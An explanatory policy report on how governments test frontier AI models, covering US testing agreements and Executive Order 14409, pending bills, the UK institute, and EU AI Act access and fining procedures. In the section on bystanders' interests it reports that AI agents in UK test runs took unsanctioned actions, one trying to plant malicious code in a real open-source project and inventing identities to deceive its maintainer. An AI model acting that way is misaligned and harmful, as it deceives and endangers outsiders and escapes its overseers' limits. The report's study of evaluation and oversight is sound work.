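# Procedural safeguards for government evaluations of AI models

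## How governments test AI models and what a result can do

A government evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour, carried out by or for a public body. Most of these tests are of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether its safeguards work, and how it compares with models from other countries. The practice is new. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a testing institute in November 2023, and both still depend on companies to give them access to models before release.

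Companies test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for governments to test them too. Developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and tests that involve national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. For example, a company cannot easily check a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent against classified weapons data.

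ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI evaluation with car safety testing, an older form of government testing. The US road safety regulator puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. AI evaluation in the US and the UK lacks most of this system. No national statute in either country requires a company to submit a model for testing, no agreed standard defines a pass, and the public may never learn that a test took place.

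### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes a test in which three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Security reviewers had checked the network's design, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's companion post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

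A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor for dangerous use. The tester looks for a jailbreak, a way to get past these protections. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the technical documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found.

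Capability testers often ask for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. This makes the results easy to misread. The Zero Energy runs took place with cyber safeguards disabled, and the institute warned that they do not show how the models perform in public deployment. What a model can do without safeguards still matters, since safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. But an official deciding whether to keep a model off the market also needs to know how well its safeguards work, which a capability test does not measure.

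Evaluators also compare models with one another. The US testing centre examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and concluded that it underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). Some comparisons are unrelated to danger. A separate US government service grades models' performance in selected areas, using data reserved for the tests (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

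Any of these tests can happen before or after a model's release. Testing a model before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. So does testing a version with the safeguards removed, unless the developer has published the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone, including a government, can download and test an open-weight model, so its developer cannot make access conditional on a hearing before the results come out.

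### Who does the testing

In the United States, the main civilian tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in foreign models.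 Its listed tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought the security agencies into model testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA designs the testing scheme with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role.

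The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI systems for the British government before and after launch. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By late 2025 it had two years of results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas tested as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The institute has no statutory powers. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already give it their recent core models before release. Narayan did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

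The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider that refuses.

### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

The American programme began with Anthropic and OpenAI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each company on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum set up access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial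 Intelligence* (2026) points out.

When the name changed in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Testing continued, although observers had expected a shift from safety to acceleration.

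On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not name the models, but it said that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the older partnerships continued under revised terms. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website later in May without explanation.

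The programme grew more secretive from June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

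Outsiders cannot read the framework under which the government tests a company's model, but work on testing methods has stayed more open. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comment, until 22 February, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Four routes from a result to a consequence

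A result has a material consequence when it affects a developer or its users, for instance by delaying a release, reducing sales or restricting access. This can happen in four ways, only one of which requires a legal order.

The simplest way a test result can have an effect is through publicity. When a government laboratory reports that a model is less secure than its rivals, customers and investors may act on the report whether or not any agency does. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with other models was such a report, from a centre whose mission includes American leadership in AI. A reader would want to see the method for that reason, though the mission does not make the finding wrong. A published capability result can also hurt a company if more people see the headline than the warning that the safeguards were off.

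In procurement, a test result can decide whether a government buys a product. Governments buy AI in quantity, and a purchasing office can make a test a condition of purchase. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, told US national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An evaluation is an obvious way to show whether a product meets this description. There is less evidence for this route than for the others, because buyers seldom explain why they did not choose a product.

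Release timing matters most to companies that compete to launch first. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose and which get the model before its general release. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. But according to Transformer, the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and from the company's side that looks much like licensing. A private finding can also delay a release, but less visibly. The AI Security Institute lists support for companies' "safety-related decisions" among the benefits of its early access, and if a company holds a model back after hearing the institute's findings, outsiders may see only the company's choice.

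The most forceful route is legal restriction, which the Commerce Department used in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the evaluation influenced the decision. A government can thus have a model's test results and still restrict the model for other reasons. Anyone who wants to contest such an order first has to find out what it was based on.

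The other three routes pose a different problem, which is that a company may have no decision to appeal. US courts usually review only a final agency action, a decision that completes an agency's process and has legal effect. A company that loses customers after a critical report, or waits a month for informal approval, may be harmed without any such decision having been made.

### What a procedural safeguard is

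A procedural safeguard is a rule about how officials run an evaluation and use its result, not about how safe a model must be. Examples include a written limit on what testers may examine and a developer's right to see a finding and respond to it before publication. The term does not cover the safeguards inside a model, such as refusals and classifiers, which are among the things governments test.

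The tested company has an interest in safeguards because testers can make mistakes, and a mistaken finding may prevent a launch. The company also hands over material it would normally guard closely. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about model architecture and training data, and warns that storing these details in federal systems could attract attackers.

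The public needs the rules for partly opposite reasons, because a finding can be too lenient or officials can suppress it. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the government might alter or mute CAISSI's results in deference to the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to evaluate the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the conclusions. Voluntary testing can also miss problems if a large developer doesn't take part or the review period is too short.

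Bystanders also have a stake, because government tests can reach people who have not agreed to take part. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 by agents running on Mythos 5 and two by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In the worst case, eWeek reports, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer. It failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm.

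These interests sometimes conflict. Confidentiality protects a company's secrets but can also hide a weak test. Giving the company time to reply prevents errors, but if the model is already on sale and the finding is right, the danger continues during the delay. There is also disagreement about whether evaluation should be compulsory. Some US bills would require pre-deployment evaluation for certain models, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May 2026 agreements as a way of bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". Procedure matters either way, because compulsory orders have to survive court challenges and voluntary testing depends on companies trusting the terms enough to keep taking part.

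An evaluation that ends in a contested restriction passes through eight steps, and each raises its own question of procedure:

1. Authority: which statute, order or agreement allows the public body to test the model or act on the result?
2. Scope: which models and risks may it examine, and for how long?
3. Test: what access do the testers get, and under what conditions do they work?
4. Finding: how much evidence do they need before they state a conclusion?
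5. Disclosure: who learns the result, and when?
6. Correction: how can the developer or anyone else get an error put right?
7. Restriction: what must officials show before they limit a model's release or use?
8. Review: who outside the deciding agency can overturn the decision?

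## Voluntary agreements, executive orders and statutes as a legal basis

A legal basis is the statute, order or agreement that authorises a public body to test a model or act on the result. Permission to run a test does not oblige the developer to submit a model, nor does it allow the public body to restrict the model afterwards. In the United States, permission comes mostly from the developer's consent, and the powers to restrict a model come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control.

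### What an agreement can support

A testing centre needs very little legal authority once a developer consents, because NIST may do research on AI and a company may show its product to whomever it likes. The agreement specifies which versions the company hands over, who in government may see them, how long officials keep the data and whether they may publish.

The public knows the terms of the American agreements only from the announcements of 2024 and May 2026. These describe the access that companies give, but leave unclear whether a company can withdraw partway through a test, whether it sees findings first, and whether the Commerce Department may use what it learns against the company.

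A voluntary agreement places no obligations on a developer that does not sign it, and a promise from NIST may not bind the NSA or the officials who run export controls. A developer also cannot consent on behalf of third parties, such as the open-source maintainer whom an AI agent tried to deceive during the UK institute's tests in July.

On the day NIST announced the May agreements, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the government could still achieve a lot by consent. They found no power to make testing compulsory that they expected to survive in court. The Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would both have to be stretched to cover it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 came closer, and President Biden had relied on it for testing requirements in a 2023 order. But Title I lets the president give defence contracts priority,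 Title III supports the production of critical goods, and Title VII lets officials gather information about industry, for instance by inspecting books and records. Ball and Frazier doubted that any of these provisions allows the government to force disclosure of a commercial model with little connection to a specific defence effort.

Their alternative uses powers that agencies already have. A lab with a materially more capable model would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose critical infrastructure or local governments to attack, it would tell CISA, the civilian cyber agency. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the statutory trigger for extra help. The director could use an existing fund to pay for vulnerability assessments and network protection.

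This needs no new power because it gives defenders warning and money and leaves the developer free to release the model. The trigger may be harder to meet than Ball and Frazier suggest. They argue that mass release of such a model would probably count as significant, but the wording also requires a specific incident, and a new model can make many attacks more likely without making any particular one foreseeable. The labs would also have to agree. Ball and Frazier expected them to, partly because refusing would look terrible after an attack and partly because a voluntary system is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one.

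### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to impose duties on a private company. The order is within that limit because all its commands are directed at officials.

Section 3(a) provides for classified cyber assessments, which the NSA director uses to designate covered frontier models. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn its own result. Section 3(a) does not require the developer's consent for a designation, although the designation by itself imposes no duty.

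Section 3(b) sets out a voluntary framework for the 30-day government access and the joint choice of trusted partners. Developers can also use it to ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. The access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on "use" could include a promise that officials will not use what they learn against the company. The order leaves that to the framework, which is not public.

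Section 3(c), the disclaimer that the administration's supporters rely on, provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer therefore applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority other laws give to federal agencies. Because the order neither creates nor removes licensing power, the government could disclaim licensing and restrict Anthropic's models through export controls in the same year. In July, the Congressional Research Service compared the two approaches and suggested that Congress consider the effect on companies' compliance.

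Under section 5(c), the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Executive orders usually end with this language. Here it means that if officials kept a model for 45 days, or showed its architecture to a trusted partner that competes with its developer, the developer could not sue under the order. It would need another source of rights, such as an enforceable contract or the general law on trade secrets and agency conduct.

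A president can also revoke an executive order immediately. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, which ended its testing requirements.

### The White House accord

The administration added a third kind of document on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding" in its headline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

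The accord gave no dates. In December, the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them in a post on X, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

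None of these commitments gives a public body access to a model, so the accord does not provide a legal basis for government evaluations. A company that announced an auditor and never hired one might face a claim that it had misled customers, but that claim would be about its statement, not the safety of its model. The government's role may grow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

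### When "voluntary" becomes compulsion

All these arrangements are labelled voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become a standard of care, and that companies that decline to take part may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations. Some of that pressure comes from competitors and customers, and few legal rules apply to it. More apply to pressure from officials.

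The leading American case on officials pressuring companies is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and indicated that the regulator would be more lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a company with government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

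To tell persuasion from a threat, the Court looked at the whole context, with help from four considerations that lower courts had developed:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener
- whether the listener perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

An invitation to send a model to CAISI looks like persuasion if it doesn't mention what follows a refusal, but like a threat if it comes with a remark about the company's export licences. The official's authority over the company also matters, which is awkward for the United States because the Commerce Department both houses the testing centre and issues export restrictions. After the action against Anthropic, a company will probably think of consequences even if a Commerce official doesn't mention them. A warning that Congress may legislate is weaker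 evidence of coercion, since the official who gives it cannot carry it out alone.

The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is hard to judge by this measure, because the delay alone does not show what officials told the company or what OpenAI believed would happen if it went ahead. Keeping a written record of such conversations would be a safeguard that takes little effort, and without one neither a court nor the public can tell whether officials made a request or gave an order.

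*Vullo* is also limited to protecting speech, and courts have not settled how far a model or its outputs count as the developer's speech. If officials used a test to press a company into changing its chatbot's political answers, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*. Pressure to submit a model for a hacking test would resemble it much less, and a company might have to argue instead that the agency had exceeded its powers. Even a good claim may bring no damages. In 2025 an appeals court granted Vullo immunity because the law had not been clearly established when she acted.

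Section 141 of the draft Great American AI Act would order a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content moderation and expression, with recommendations for redress, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. As summarised, the study would not cover pressure to submit a model for testing.

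### H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US testing centre, though members have tried for at least two years. In September 2024 a House committee approved a bill for a similar centre, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed the bill (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). On 18 June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a successor, H.R. 9363, with support from both parties.

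The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The centre's director would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies able to develop or evaluate frontier systems. Under these agreements, the centre would run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director could also assess foreign systems and any other AI system that seemed relevant, publish evaluations, and send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

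The centre would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority and could not make a company submit a model. As introduced, the bill gives a company no right to see or respond to a finding before the director publishes it.

Subsection (e) offers companies their main protection. Information that a developer shares with the director would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the director could not make it public without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a similar bar on regulatory use of the cyber threat data that companies share with the government.

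How much this protects developers depends on the meaning of "regulate". An export-licence requirement regulates an activity, so under the bill the Commerce Department could not have based one on information a developer had given the centre. It could still have relied on other evidence, including tests of the public version of a model. A purchasing office that turns a product down is probably not regulating anyone. The protection is also in some tension with the director's power to publish evaluations, because the bill does not make clear whether a finding drawn from a developer's unreleased model counts as the developer's information.

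The bar on agencies using shared information has a serious drawback. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. They could tell the developer and brief the White House, but no agency could use the shared information to stop the release. The best defence of the bar is that without it, companies would stop giving testers models with the safeguards off, and the testers would not have made the discovery.

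Two weeks before H.R. 9363, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) also provides for a centre, with 27 duties ranging from evaluating AI systems to listing priority occupations for job training. The two versions of the centre differ most in their duties besides testing.

| | H.R. 9363, as introduced | Great American AI Act draft, section 102 |
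|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A required process for agreements with companies | No set process for agreements |
| Shared information | No publication without consent; no use to regulate | The same |
| Role in enforcement | None | Licenses private auditors and refers matters to the Attorney General |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers |
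| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The draft gives the centre two roles that are hard to reconcile. The centre would receive audit results and refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement, but no government could regulate a company using information that the company gave the centre under the same list of duties. A developer facing a penalty could argue that this bar covers the audit that prompted the case.

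Obernolte has since pursued the two roles in separate bills. H.R. 9363 keeps the testing centre and the bar. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of the larger draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing auditors and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

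Neither bill is law. The House Science Committee approved an amended H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0, and that vote was still the latest action on the bill in early August, according to the bill tracker Modern Action. The larger draft was still a discussion text when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it in June. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

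### Britain's institute without a statute

UK AISI also has no founding statute. British ministers can hire staff and make agreements much as a private person can, and Parliament approves the funding. This is enough to test models when developers consent. Without a statute, ministers can also reshape the institute at will, as they did in February 2025 when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

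The Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. By early December 2026 the government had introduced no such bill, although the AI minister had left the option open in July.

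Britain therefore relies on goodwill even more than the United States does, whereas the European Commission can demand access under the EU AI Act. This may have an advantage, because the department that houses the British institute does not issue export licences, so a company that declines a test has less reason to fear retaliation from that department. But the institute cannot compel a developer that refuses, and no statute limits what it may do with a model once it has one.

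### Whether to codify

The usual reason for putting a testing centre into statute is stability, and the American record supports it, as the US centre has had three names in three years. A statute would fix the centre's purpose and require annual reports to Congress. It could also bind officials in a way that Executive Order 14409 expressly does not, because a company could ask a court to enforce a statutory bar on the use of its information.

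The drawback of a statute is its rigidity. H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire no more than 15 technical experts under a special pay authority. Obernolte withdrew amendments that would have allowed as many experts as the work required and raised the budget to $100 million. The budget stayed at $20 million a year, well under a third of what UK AISI reports spending. Lists of risks also go out of date quickly. In a single session, the committee added standards for AI agents and assessments of AI that does its own research and development. The expiry dates in both texts force Congress to revisit the provisions, but they also bring back some of the uncertainty that a statute should remove.

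People who distrust government control of AI also worry that a testing centre will become the base for wider powers. They have some evidence from the summer of 2026. A draft in early June would have had the centre license auditors, and by late July a bill from the same sponsors would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend models. Trahan's office calls the new Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow" in its *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but a later Congress could widen it. People who want a power to block dangerous models see that same progression as the purpose of legislating.

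The lack of an AI statute has not kept the government's powers small, which weakens the worry about passing one. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export-control law. Without a new statute, developers would realistically still be subject to old laws that Congress wrote with other products in mind. This favours a statute with explicit limits, provided that it covers the officials who do the testing.

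H.R. 9363's confidentiality rules and its bar on regulatory use would apply only to information that a company gives to the director of the NIST centre. A company that gives a model to the NSA under Executive Order 14409 would get neither protection, and the most secretive part of American testing would still depend on an order that the next president can revoke. Congress could extend the protections, but it would first need to know what they should cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made this point in September, when it urged the White House to give lawmakers full access to the testing framework while they drafted rules for frontier AI.

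## Compulsory access to models and its limits

A government that can demand access to a model does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the law has to settle questions that voluntary testing can leave to an agreement: when officials may demand access, how much of the model they may see, and what a company can do if it thinks a demand goes too far. The EU AI Act has the most detailed answers so far. Its rules on general-purpose AI models apply to "providers", the companies that offer these models in the EU. The providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

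### What can trigger an EU evaluation

An evaluation can begin with a warning from outside the Commission. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, allows a scientific panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is a model "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, and an alert requires a majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must set out facts and reasons. The AI Office then decides whether to investigate.

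Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself on two grounds. The Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the documents it obtained are insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. These grounds are loose, because the Office itself judges whether the documents are sufficient, and the words "in particular" let it investigate a systemic risk without any alert. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the consent of the Board or anyone else outside the Commission to start an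 evaluation.

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The provider, and later a court, can then check the testers' demands against the request.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to learn about the company's own tests and safeguards. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only when these are not enough. Dialogue is quicker and avoids a legal fight. But a company that gives access to its model during an informal dialogue may never receive the written reasons that a formal request must contain.

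### How far access goes

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

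Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and more. The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so it could not, for instance, slow the model down until a long test became impossible.

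The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The decision requesting access must also specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. A provider can reasonably ask why testers need a model's weights if their stated purpose is to check whether a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, whereas the need is obvious if they want to find out what a thief could do with the model. The regulation does not require officials to try an API first and explain why it was not enough before they request the weights.

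The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is reasonable, because a company that can read the test questions can train its next model to pass them. But the log is also the company's only independent record of the test, and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to keep one in its place. If an agent under test attacked an outside system, as happened in the UK institute's July runs, investigators would depend on whatever the testers had chosen to save. Sealed logs held by a third party would address both concerns.

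### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and look at contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests and commit to confidentiality and security protocols.

A provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks independence or competence. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, which is a high standard. Nothing in the regulation suspends the test while the Commission considers them, so an expert with a conflict of interest may see the weights before it decides.

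The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators directly, without a call for applications. A panel member could therefore vote for an alert about a model and then help to evaluate it. The regulation's list of factors to consider includes earlier evaluation work for the Commission but not a vote for the alert. The practical explanation for this overlap is that few people can test a frontier model, and many of the best work for the companies that build them. But the panel has 60 members, so barring anyone who voted for an alert from the resulting evaluation would still cause little difficulty.

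### Replies, measures and fines

After an evaluation, the Commission can "request" measures under Article 93, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. It can require a provider to mitigate a risk only if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The next clause, on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore requires less evidence for a recall than for mitigation. EU courts would probably correct this through the general principle of proportionality, but the text does not settle the question. If a provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

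Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that makers and sellers of ordinary goods have under Article 18 of a product-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Recital 164, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), calls this "a safeguard" for cases that the Act's own procedures do not cover. Fines have a separate procedure, so a provider's rights depend on which action the Commission is taking.

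| Step | Time to respond | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information or access | Whatever the Commission sets | Stated legal basis, purpose and possible fines |
| Restriction, recall or other measure | At least 10 working days, unless too urgent | Exact grounds, and notice of remedies |
| Measure too urgent for a prior hearing | None beforehand | A hearing as soon as possible, then a prompt review |
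| Fine | At least 21 days after preliminary findings | Access to the Commission's file |

It is unclear whether the 10 working days also apply before the Commission demands access. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", and the implementing regulation treats a request for access as a decision, so a provider could reasonably argue that they do. The Commission could answer that two weeks' warning gives a company time to alter the model.

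*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for refusing access. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. Its investigative steps, including a request for access, restart that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

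Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider may submit up to 50 pages of observations, plus evidence. It receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but its employees cannot. This is awkward in a dispute about a test, because the engineers who understand the model best have to rely on outsiders. The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether these include the testers' raw transcripts, which a provider would need most to show that a test had gone wrong.

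The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, a power that Articles 90 to 94 do not mention. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. They require a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and the regulation sets no maximum duration for them. A provider might argue that rules meant to set out "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards" cannot create a new power to block a product. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only allows it to do so sooner.

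### Wider powers over products built on a model

In 2026, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They added a second set of powers, which covers AI systems, the products built on models. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A company's chatbot can fall under these rules while the model inside it falls under Article 92.

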